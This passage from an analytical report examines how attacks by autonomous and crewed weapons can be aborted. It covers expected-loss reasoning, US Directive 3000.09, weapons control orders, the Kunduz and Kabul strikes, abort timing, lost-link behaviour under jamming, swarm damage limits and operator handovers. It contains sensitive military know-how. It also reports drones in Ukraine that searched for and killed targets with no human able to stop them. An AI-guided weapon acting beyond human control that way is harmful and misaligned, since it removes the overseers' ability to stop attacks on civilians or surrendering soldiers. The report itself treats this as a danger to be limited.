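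Suspending an attack has an expected loss of less than *V*, because the target may still be there later. Suppose that five more minutes of circling would settle whether the truck is military, with a one in five chance that it disappears in the meantime. If the truck is military, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2*V* instead of *V*. With *H* = 9*V*, waiting is better than striking when the chance that the truck is not military exceeds 0.2/9.2, or about 2%. An operator who puts that chance at 3% should therefore wait, but she should abandon the attack outright only if she puts it above 10%. The ship's captain gains nothing from a delay, because the missile will arrive before it ends.

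Commanders can use the calculation to stop earlier than the law requires, but not later. If the object approaching the ship might be an airliner and the captain still judged that *V* = 4*H*, following the calculation would mean firing even with a 79% chance that the object was an airliner. Norway's more-likely-than-not standard would forbid this, however valuable the ship was. A high *V* also does not excuse continuing once it is apparent that the target is civilian.

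It is also hard to know *p*, because the weapon's own confidence score can be misleading. A commander who wanted to abort above 10% error might set the minimum score at 90%, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explains why that could fail. The score describes how well an image fits what the weapon's software learned in training. If a ground robot reports 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck, the true probability of error might still be far above 5%. The enemy could have put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it, or fog could be making every vehicle look like a truck. A minimum score is still worth having, but it needs to be stricter where the enemy uses decoys or where conditions differ from those in training.

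### The American termination rule

Directive 3000.09 sets one compulsory abort criterion for American weapons. A system that cannot finish an engagement within its commander's limits must terminate it or obtain operator input. If the system has no working link to its operator, it must terminate the engagement.

The rule is on a list of results in which testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence", so it is more a standard for designing and approving weapons than an instruction to a crew in battle. The directive makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The weapon can apply only the limits that someone has entered, so a commander who wants the drone to stay clear of a village has to draw a search area that excludes it.

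The 2012 directive, as quoted by CNAS, already required weapons to finish within a suitable time or else to stop or ask the operator. The 2023 version added the limit on area and the reference to other constraints. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that the 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" these results, while the 2023 text requires only sufficient confidence.

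Another change affects how people can stop a malfunctioning weapon. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defended bases from special senior approval only if people were at the same site, where they could shut the weapons down by hand. The 2023 version dropped this condition and extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. With either kind of weapon, the nearest person able to stop it may need a network to do so.

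It is unclear whether the latest revision will change any of this. The update the White House ordered was probably due in early September, since Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) appeared on 8 June. It was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it and recommended clearer definitions but proposed nothing about termination. No revised text appears to have been published since. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had approved the new command's mission, but did not mention the directive. The 2023 wording therefore remains the best guide to the rule.

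### How criteria become orders

One way to get abort criteria to the people and machines that do the firing is through the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use force. In the United States, the defense secretary approves the standing rules. Lower-level commanders can generally make them stricter for their own forces but need permission from above to relax them. For example, a commander could forbid drone strikes within 500 metres of a friendly unit, even if the standing rules would allow them.

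Air defence has a more compact system. US joint doctrine uses three "weapons control" states, which determine what a crew may fire at, and two orders that stop fire already under way. Close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly ground troops, has its own abort call.

| Order | What it means | Who normally gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly | The area air defence commander, or a commander with delegated authority |
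| Weapons tight | Crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile | The same, though a local commander may impose it as a stricter state |
| Weapons hold | Crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | The same, though a local commander may impose it as a stricter state |
| Cease fire | Crews stop firing at a target but keep tracking it, and missiles in flight continue | The headquarters controlling the engagement |
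| Hold fire | Crews stop firing in an emergency and must prevent missiles in flight from hitting, if technically possible | The headquarters controlling the engagement |
| Abort, in close air support | The aircraft breaks off its attack | The controller directing the attack, while the aircrew may also break off |

The three states fix in advance how much doubt a crew may accept. A crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A headquarters has more reason to order weapons free when it expects a heavy raid and few friendly aircraft are flying, because an attacker that gets through could do serious harm and mistaken shootdowns are less likely. Weapons tight makes more sense once friendly aircraft start returning through the area. In effect, the headquarters has estimated *V* and *H* for the whole area so that each crew does not have to.

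If headquarters radios a change from weapons free to weapons tight, somebody has to change an automatic weapon's mode or target profile. Until then, the weapon will keep firing under the old rule. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a commander can adjust a system's degree of autonomy as conditions change, and whether the system can do so itself under preset rules. They also ask whether it can keep navigating and collecting data while a person takes over only the use of force. A battery with that option could move to weapons hold and keep its sensors running.

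The orders "cease fire" and "hold fire" are easy to confuse, and the difference can decide whether an aircraft survives. Unlike "cease fire", "hold fire" aborts an attack by a missile that has already launched, provided the missile can receive the command. Neither order means a ceasefire between the warring sides, although a ceasefire may be the reason for giving either order.

In close air support, a specially trained controller, usually on the ground, guides the pilot to the target and gives clearance to attack. Under US joint doctrine, controllers must call off the attack if the aircraft is lining up on the wrong target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if the aircrew's safety requires it. The pilot and controller can agree on an abort code beforehand to guard against false calls from an enemy who breaks into the radio channel. Without a code, the controller says "abort" three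 times.

One form of this control, known as "Type 3", comes close to supervising an autonomous weapon. The controller sets limits, such as a time, an area or a set of targets, and the pilot may make several attacks within them without separate clearance for each. The controller keeps the authority to abort throughout. Directive 3000.09 similarly replaces separate approvals with limits. However, a pilot who notices something the limits failed to anticipate, such as a school bus, can break off the attack, while current autonomous weapons may not detect it at all.

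American targeting doctrine may be moving closer to this arrangement for AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems where humans initiate them. If AI starts the action, abort criteria and the power to stop it become a larger part of the human role. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018, so how the revision treats aborts is not publicly known.

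### Who may stop and who may resume

Military practice often makes it easier to stop firing than to start. American artillery crews obey a "check firing" command from anyone who sees a danger, regardless of rank. A local commander can tighten air-defence restrictions on firing but not loosen them. This arrangement makes sense when a mistaken strike would do much more harm than a strike missed because of a needless pause.

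The same principle would let an operator suspend a drone strike on her own judgement, while reserving the decision to resume for the commander. But it raises a security problem. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether an autonomous system will accept instructions only from the people designated as accountable for it. A weapon that strictly followed this rule would ignore a nearby soldier shouting for it to stop, but a looser rule would let the enemy disarm it with a false message. A few false aborts may be tolerable for a drone hunting parked radars, but they would not be for a ship's last defence against missiles, where every abort order would need proof of its origin.

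Authority can also disappear when one commander hands control of a weapon to another. If each thinks the other is watching, nobody will give the order to stop. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the system is notified of the transfer and whether it reverts to a minimal-risk condition if the transfer fails. In the radar attack, the weapon might keep circling without permission to strike until one of the two commanders acknowledged responsibility.

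Some weapons act too quickly for anyone to use this authority. An American bomb dispenser, the CBU-105, releases 40 small warheads that search for armoured vehicles and strike within seconds. CNAS calculates that supervising each warhead individually would require 40 operators. It suggests that designers could sometimes build in points for a controller to review the weapon's status and stop, continue or change the plan, but these would have to come before the release. A commander can only decide beforehand what the warheads may do in the last few seconds.

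### Directives written before deployment

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for situations in which nobody can intervene in time. She names it by analogy with advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would use the document to set out in advance what an autonomous system may and may not do, and would remain responsible for what the system did while out of contact.

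The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the mission in simulation, slowing down decisions the machine makes in milliseconds and speeding up voyages lasting weeks, so that people could follow both. They would derive the system's conditions and permitted actions from these trials. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor readings with the directive's scenarios to identify differences from the expected conditions. It would also keep a record to send once contact resumed.

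Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive, including a description of the system, the conditions in which it may operate, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and safety procedures. The directive would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates close enough to intervene. The commander who signs it would need to know the system intimately. The higher commander would generally have to understand the directive too and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Abort criteria do not have a separate heading, though they would fit among the mission limits and safety procedures. They should have one, so that anyone checking the document can see at once what would make the weapon stop.

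Experience in medicine gives some reason for caution. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. War is no easier to predict. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. Both points are fair, but a machine that never departs from its directive will continue when an experienced commander would have seen that the plan no longer made sense.

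The wording of the directive could reduce this problem. Listing the conditions for continuing, and requiring the weapon to stop if it cannot confirm all of them, will catch some dangers that a list of reasons to stop would miss because its writers did not think of them. The weapon will also abort wrongly more often, which may be acceptable for a drone searching for parked radars but not for a ship under attack. Devitt offers the directive as a framework for others to develop and reports no field trial, so there is no evidence yet that it would work better than its medical model.

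### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft with heavy guns and a human crew, attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation, released by Central Command in April 2016, shows how an attack can continue when the information needed to stop it is already available.

The crew took off early to help troops on the ground, without a normal briefing or the list of sites they must not strike. In flight, an equipment failure cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. The crew were looking for a compound that Afghan forces believed the Taliban held. Fearing a missile, they had moved away from their planned orbit, which made their targeting system less accurate, and the coordinates they had received led them to an open field. They then chose the nearest large building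 that seemed to fit the description, which was the hospital.

When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the targeting system pointed to the correct compound. The coordinates now did not match the crew's visual identification, but the crew relied on the visual description. They had also seen no hostile activity at the hospital. A rule requiring them to suspend the attack whenever two methods of identification gave different results would have applied before they fired.

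The headquarters at Bagram had another chance to stop the attack. About a minute before opening fire, the crew told headquarters that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. MSF had sent its location to the US military days earlier, and the headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched. The staff also believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate support, which made *V* seem high and a pause seem harmful. Software could compare the two sets of coordinates in well under a minute, and the crew could have waited for the result before firing.

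The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. According to the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, the gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and an MSF call reached an officer at Bagram at 2:20. The headquarters did not realize the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. MSF says the attack lasted about an hour.

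## Whether an abort can still take effect

The abort window is the time between the first sign that an attack should stop and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. Within that time, someone must notice the sign, understand what it means and decide to abort, and then the order must reach the weapon and the weapon must respond. When the call from MSF reached Bagram, the gunship over Kunduz had been firing for 12 minutes, and an order to stop could still have taken effect. Once a munition is in its final dive, only seconds may remain.

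### Counting the seconds

The time available for an abort can be very short, as an example with invented figures shows. A munition is diving at 50 metres a second, and a van pulls up beside the target when the munition is 1,000 metres away, or 20 seconds from impact. The operator takes four seconds to notice the van, five to understand that it is civilian and six to decide. The command takes one second to arrive, and the munition takes two to pull out of its dive. The total is 18 seconds, so the abort works with two seconds to spare. If the van appears when the munition is 500 metres away, only 10 seconds remain, and the abort comes eight seconds too late.

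In general, if *d* is the distance to the target, *v* the speed and *T* the total time for the five steps, an abort works only when

*d*/*v* ≥ *T*.

If a munition flies at 50 metres a second and the abort chain takes 18 seconds, the chain must start while the munition is at least 900 metres from its target. At twice that speed, the minimum distance is 1,800 metres.

Preparation can save more time than a faster command link, which could save at most one second here. If the commander has already set an abort criterion for civilian vehicles, the decision might take one second instead of six, and the shortest distance at which an abort works falls to 650 metres. If software also highlights the van, so that the operator notices it in one second instead of four, the whole chain takes 10 seconds and the abort works from 500 metres with no margin. A slow video link is a bigger problem because the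 operator sees events a few seconds late.

Even when the steps of an abort fit within the available time on average, they will often take too long. If the five steps take an average of 18 seconds, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of four seconds, about 31% of aborts would take longer than 20 seconds. A commander who wanted 95% of aborts to succeed would have to allow nearly 25 seconds, or a distance of about 1,230 metres.

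The first step may also start late if the operator can't see that something is wrong. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) describes "brittle" automation, which compensates for a problem until it suddenly breaks down. For example, an unmanned boat with seaweed round its propeller raises its engine power to hold its launch position, so an operator who checks only the position sees nothing wrong. Cowen and Williams propose that such a system should warn the operator while it is still compensating, and show how quickly conditions are getting worse. They report no trial of this approach.

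Some abort windows are too short for any realistic operator to use. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes the comparison with a self-driving car. Giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control", while a brake in a slow car with an attentive driver may prevent real harm. Whether an abort button helps likewise depends on the time available and the operator's attention. An operator who has been watching an uneventful screen for hours may need more than the five seconds allowed above for understanding.

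### Grdelica and Kabul

Crewed forces can miss the chance to abort an attack. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train was crossing, killing at least ten people. An officer on the aircraft was steering the bomb by video and, according to NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, saw the train less than a second before impact.

A committee later reviewed the incident for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. It considered an outside analyst's claim that NATO had shown the bomb's video at several times its real speed, which would mean that the officer had more time to react than it appeared. Even if so, the committee thought he probably had less than seven or eight seconds. After the first bomb hit the train, the crew launched a second at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. The crew could have prevented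 the second hit by keeping the bomb on the aircraft, without having to divert a weapon in flight. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second launch was reckless, but they recommended no investigation of the attack.

US forces had more time in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota that US forces had followed for about eight hours. They believed it was carrying explosives for another attack. The strike killed the driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children.

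In November 2021, the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that surveillance video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time unless viewers were looking for one. He found no violation of the law of war, and blamed the mistake on execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

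Two minutes is more than six times as long as the 18-second chain in the example, and the missile was still on the drone. But the chain never began, because no one who could stop the strike recognised the child. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the CIA warned of possible children only seconds before the missile hit. According to records from Central Command's investigation, which *The New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit and reported in January 2023, analysts raised possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead.

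Said's finding shows that a faster link or a more manoeuvrable missile would have made little difference. A second team whose only task was to look for civilians might have helped more, and Said recommended changes of this kind. The finding does not prove that a more careful team would have seen the child in time, because Said and his reviewers already knew what had happened.

### What each way of stopping leaves behind

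Once the order arrives, the result depends on the weapon. The table compares the main technical means.

| Means | When it stops working | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Holding fire on a close-in gun | When the shells have left the barrel | Shells or fragments that fall beyond the target |
| Recalling a loitering munition | When the link fails or the dive is too low to break off | An armed drone in the air that still has to come down |
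| Steering a laser-guided bomb away | When the bomb is too low to turn far enough | An explosion, or an unexploded bomb, somewhere else |
| Redirecting a cruise missile | When the link fails or the missile is too close to its target | A live missile that needs another destination |
| Self-destruction | When the mechanism or its trigger fails | Debris, and possibly unexploded material |
| A timer or area limit | If the clock or position reading is wrong | A crashed weapon, still armed unless it also disarms itself |

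The American Phalanx, a close-in gun, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If each round takes 1.5 seconds to reach its target, about 110 are still in the air when an operator orders the gun to hold fire. Rounds that miss at sea usually fall into the water. The land-based version protects populated areas, so it uses shells that destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the danger to people on the ground but doesn't remove it.

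A loitering munition gives its operator more freedom to abort. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets an operator break off an attack shortly before impact and send the drone round again. A small loitering munition may be unable to land safely, though, so an operator who calls off the attack for good still has to find an empty place for it to crash or explode. Other models can land or come down by parachute, but then someone has to approach a drone that may still be armed.

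A laser-guided bomb homes in on laser light reflected from its target. Moving the laser spot to an empty field can divert the bomb if it still has enough height and speed to get there. Switching off the laser is less reliable, because the bomb keeps falling and may land close to the original target. The operator needs to choose the empty field before release, because searching for one afterwards uses up some of the time left to divert the bomb.

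Cruise missiles can fly for an hour or more, which leaves time to change the plan if they can receive new instructions. Operators can redirect newer versions of the American Tomahawk to an alternative target or new coordinates over a two-way satellite link. The British-French Storm Shadow has an automatic safeguard. If it can't match the scene to its stored picture of the target and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly on to a crash point that planners chose in advance. This protects civilians only if the crash point is still empty when the missile arrives.

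Timers and area limits also work without a link, but they only stop the search. What the weapon does next is a separate decision. If the radar-hunting drone's time runs out over a town, blowing it up in the air scatters fragments, while letting it glide down intact puts explosives in the street. It may be better to have the drone leave the town earlier, while it still has enough fuel. Any weapon that comes down unexploded can also kill someone days after the abort, or give the enemy a warhead to reuse.

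### Choosing what happens when the link fails

A weapon's lost-link behaviour is what it is set to do if it loses contact with its operator. The weapon can continue the attack, hold its position, return or disarm itself. The commander has to choose before launch because the weapon cannot receive a different instruction once the link is lost.

Continuing preserves the attack but removes the operator's chance to react to the van. Holding preserves both if the link is likely to return, but it uses fuel and keeps the drone near enemy air defences for longer. A munition that is already diving may be unable to hold. Returning saves the weapon, but the same interference may block the satellite signals it needs to navigate, and an enemy might follow it to the launch site. Disarming does the most to protect people near the target, though the drone is lost and can still hurt someone when it crashes.

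The age of the operator's last information makes a large difference. Suppose she was certain of the target when the link failed, and that in each minute afterwards there is a 1% chance of a change that would have made her abort. The chance that such a change has occurred is about 0.2% after ten seconds and about 45% after an hour. If hitting a wrong target is nine times as bad as sparing a right one, as in the earlier example of the truck, aborting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 10%, which happens after about ten and a half minutes. On these figures, the drone should continue if it is about to strike, but should not spend the next hour searching.

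Jamming complicates the choice because it lets the enemy decide when the link fails. If a drone always stops when it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can protect every radar within range, including radars with no civilians nearby. Many attacks may fail as a result. In a November 2024 article in The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying small attack drones had a hit rate of 30% to 50%, and new pilots as low as 10%, mainly because of jamming. He predicted a rate of about 80% for drones that AI could guide. If he was right, 100 drones that stopped on losing contact might score 30 to 50 fewer hits than 100 that continued. This estimate depends on a prediction by an official whose country was at war, and jamming was not the only cause of the misses.

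The enemy can exploit other predictable stops. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", which means using a system's known reactions to trick it. If a weapon breaks off whenever something resembling a civilian vehicle appears, an enemy has a reason to keep such vehicles, or imitations of them, beside its radars. But Scharre argues that operators can control an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do. Making the drone's reaction random would therefore confuse its own side as well as the enemy.

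It is better to set the drone's response to jamming separately for each mission and keep it secret, so that the commander can predict it without the enemy being able to. In open country with a recently confirmed radar, the drone might continue for a few minutes. Near a town, it might leave at once and disarm. An enemy that watches enough attacks may still work out the pattern, so in places with many civilians the commander may have to accept that jamming will sometimes save a lawful target.

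Letting a weapon continue towards a target that a person selected is also a much smaller concession than letting it search for a new one. The 2012 version of the American directive made this distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If they lost communications, they could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

### Ukraine's drones under jamming

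Most of the drones in Ukraine that can strike without a link appear to stay on the permitted side of that line. In *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, which he said would have been impossible without AI guidance. The drone locks on to the image of a target in its camera and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine has put dozens of such systems into use, some on thousands of drones, according to the article. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make every decision to strike.

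The software's target correction complicates this policy. Mex said that if he marks a point near a car from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car, because it has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. This is useful if he meant to mark the car, but if he meant the empty-looking trench beside it, the correction could move the strike to the car, and he could not reverse it once the link was gone.

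Drones of this kind can also lose contact without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from combat for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and hard turns sometimes break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays the interview, describes target lock as useful in the last seconds of flight. The operator can therefore lose the ability to abort before impact. In the diving example, suppose the link drops five seconds before the munition hits. The operator then has 15 seconds to notice, understand, decide and transmit. Those steps take 16 seconds, so an abort that would have worked with the link intact now fails.

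UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, another account of the same interview, reports Zhluktenko as saying that all the systems now deployed keep a human in the loop to a significant degree. But the article also mentions Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, in which Ukraine said some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) goes further and describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets under jamming. It names no such system, so Zhluktenko's account is the better guide to ordinary practice in his army.

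The clearest claim that Ukrainian drones have chosen their own human targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now has a drone company. He told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026. In his account, as summarized in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), ten drones flew to the front and attacked Russian soldiers, killing at least two. According to Smith's summary of the interview in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones switched to a mode in which onboard AI searched a defined area and attacked what it found. After the switch, they had no connection to anyone and sent no video.

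Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the test as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and benefits if people believe they work. If the drones sent no video, the evidence for the deaths must have come from another source, such as a separate reconnaissance drone. Whether or not the test happened as reported, the mode he describes has no abort window once it starts. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area. No one could have called off the attack if a soldier there had tried to surrender.

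Physical evidence supports a later case involving a Russian drone. On 6 July 2026, the drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) credits the story to *The New York Times*. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a campaign newsletter that also draws on the *Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna.

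This drone may not have been autonomous under the American definition. If its operators chose the tanks at that station, they may have selected a "specific target group", which the computer merely found. The missing antenna matters more for an abort than the label does, because without an antenna nobody could have turned the drone away when it began flying too low, or stopped it if they had seen people sheltering nearby. Even with a link, an operator might not have reacted before the drone hit the wall.

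Longer flights without contact give such errors more time to develop. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. He therefore expects that operators will still be needed to guide the drone to the target area first. At 150 kilometres an hour, the flight would take 80 minutes. In the example with a 1% risk each minute, the chance of a change that called for an abort would reach 55% before the drone arrived.

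### How much damage comes first

An abort that comes too late to stop the first strike may still prevent the second. Scharre therefore measures the risk of an autonomous weapon partly by its "damage potential", the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a human can correct it. This depends on how dangerous each strike is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both run the same faulty software.

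An operator who must approve each strike may approve a bad one, see the result and refuse the next. An unsupervised autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons separates single-use munitions from drones that can return and fly again. A faulty Harpy, which is single-use, can dive on only one wrong target, whereas a reusable drone with four missiles could hit four.

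The problem grows when many weapons share the same software, because they are likely to share its faults. Scharre cites studies in which rigorous testing reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code, which would still leave 100 to 500 errors in a million lines. He also recounts how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had missed this fault, and because it affected every aircraft at once, having more than one F-22 gave no protection against it.

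For a swarm, a rough upper limit on the number of wrong strikes is

*n* × min(*m*, *rT*),

where *n* is the number of drones, *m* the number of munitions each carries, *r* the number of strikes each makes per minute and *T* the minutes from failure to a successful stop. Suppose that a reusable drone carries four missiles and strikes once every five minutes, and that it takes ten minutes to stop it. It could make two wrong strikes. Fifty drones with the same fault could make 100. Cutting the delay to five minutes would halve that number, and so would sending 25 drones.

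These figures assume that one order can stop the whole swarm. If an operator has to check and stop the drones one at a time, at 15 seconds each, the fiftieth drone continues for twelve and a half minutes. A group order is much faster, but it also stops the drones that are working properly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cause of the first mistake. If fog blinded one camera, the operator can override that drone and let the others continue. If the target profile is wrong, every drone has the same profile, so a single mistaken strike is strong evidence that all of them are unreliable. An operator who cannot tell what caused the mistake should suspend the whole swarm while she finds out, unless the swarm is defending people from an attack already under way.

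The order also has to reach every drone. Drones in a swarm can relay messages to one that has lost its direct link, but jamming may cut off part of the group. The operator then needs to know which drones have confirmed the order, and the rest will follow their lost-link setting. If that setting is "continue", the abort stops only the drones still in contact.

Scharre notes that a military can at least correct a fully autonomous weapon before its next mission. To do that, someone has to find out what went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that after a jammed mission it may be impossible to verify what a drone saw or attacked. A reusable drone can return with its records, but a one-way drone usually destroys them. A commander might therefore launch a second group of one-way drones with the same fault as the first.

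If the Bakhmut account is accurate, no order could have reached the ten drones after they began their search. From then on, only their number, explosives, batteries and search boundaries would have limited the harm they could do. The ICRC's proposed treaty would restrict the duration, area and scale of such operations, and each of these limits reduces the damage a failing swarm can do even when nobody can stop it.

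## How situational understanding passes between machine and human

A long abort window does not help an operator who does not know that the attack has gone wrong. In Kabul there was time to stop the attack, but nobody who could have stopped it recognised the child on the video. The American team lacked situational understanding, the knowledge of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

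Those three parts come from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with automation. She describes them as levels of understanding: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a tactical commander who perceives the location and type of the forces in an area, comprehends how the arrival of several enemy aircraft affects the mission, and projects where those aircraft will attack.

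An abort decision needs all three levels. In the radar attack, the operator first has to perceive that a van has stopped beside the radar. She then has to comprehend that the van is civilian and that the commander's approval no longer fits the facts. Finally, she has to project that the munition will dive in about 40 seconds and that the van will probably still be there when it hits. A mistake at any level can kill the people in the van. For example, an operator who sees the van and knows it is civilian may still act too late if she thinks the munition will circle for another minute.

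She therefore has to understand the weapon as well as the place it is attacking. Users must know enough about both to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Operators of loitering munitions may follow the attack through the munition's own sensors or through separate surveillance, such as the second drone in the example. An operator who uses both also needs to know how old each picture is.

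### Alarms, explanations and handovers

A handover passes a decision between machine and human, along with the understanding needed to make it, whereas an alarm only calls for attention. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots received the controls and a series of warnings, but had to work out for themselves what was wrong. They had more than four minutes but never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Boulanin and colleagues cite the crash as an example of the harm a sudden transfer of control can do.

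A display that explains the machine's behaviour can help with a handover, but it does not itself hand the decision to the operator. It might show that the munition has chosen a radar because the signal matches the target profile, while the software still decides whether to strike. Puscas separates displays that show the machine's behaviour in real time from explanations that reconstruct it afterwards. Only the real-time display can help with the attack in progress, though the later explanation may help the operator predict what the munition will do on its next flight.

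The operator and the system maintain a shared understanding between handovers. If the operator has followed the search from the start and the munition's limits reflect the commander's latest orders, a handover only has to cover the most recent change. But if she has spent the past half hour on another task, it has to cover everything she missed.

### The steps of a handover

The best-studied handovers take place in cars that drive themselves under some conditions. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When the car encounters a situation it was not designed to handle, it signals the driver to take over and begins a precautionary action such as slowing down. The driver stops any other activity, such as watching a video, assesses the road and starts to steer or brake. A handover from an autonomous weapon can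 follow a similar sequence, though the decision is harder and control may later pass back to the machine.

The first step in a handover is a trigger, either an abort criterion being met, such as a vehicle coming within 100 metres of the target, or a situation that the software cannot classify. For the second kind, Puscas reports proposals for systems that would prompt the operator with "I need input" or "I do not know". The munition in the example cannot detect the van, so it cannot start the handover in either way. Unless other software is analysing the second drone's video, the operator has to notice the van and begin the handover herself.

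The system then reports what has happened. While the operator reads the report, the munition should do the equivalent of slowing down, which for a loitering munition means continuing to circle.

Next, the operator has to find out what is there now, work out what it means for the attack, and predict what the van and the munition will do. A report that lists only the changes of the past minute will mislead her if she last looked ten minutes ago. If time allows, she should also check the most important fact against a second source, because a faulty sensor could have caused both the trigger and the report.

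She can then wait, reject this radar, cancel the attack or let it go ahead. If she has to refer the decision to the commander, there is a second handover, this time between two people, and the commander may know even less than she did about the last few minutes.

The display should show when the munition received an order to hold and when it carried out the order. An operator who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the munition is holding, because either the order or only the reply may have been lost.

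Finally, the operator may return control to the machine, a step that is easy to neglect. Puscas describes research in which drivers crashed because they believed the car was more automated than it was at that moment. The risk was particularly high between partial and high automation. An operator could make a similar mistake by believing the munition was still waiting when it had already resumed its search. The munition should resume only on an explicit order, and the display should then show the new mode and limits until she acknowledges them.

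### A message from a loitering munition

A useful message covers the target and the evidence for it, the system's confidence, what has changed, the time left, the options and what will happen if nobody answers. If software in the control station compares the second drone's video with the scene at launch and detects the van, the operator might receive the following message.

| Part of the message | Wording |
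|---|---|
| Target and evidence | Radio signal matches the air-defence radar profile. Position agrees with yesterday's reconnaissance. |
| Confidence | Radar: strong match. Vehicle: type unknown. |
| What has changed | One vehicle stopped 15 metres from the radar 20 seconds ago. No vehicles in the area at launch. |
| Time left | The munition can circle for 6 minutes and still fly home. |
| Options | Keep circling, look for another radar, fly home or strike. |
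| If nobody answers | The munition flies home in 6 minutes without striking. |

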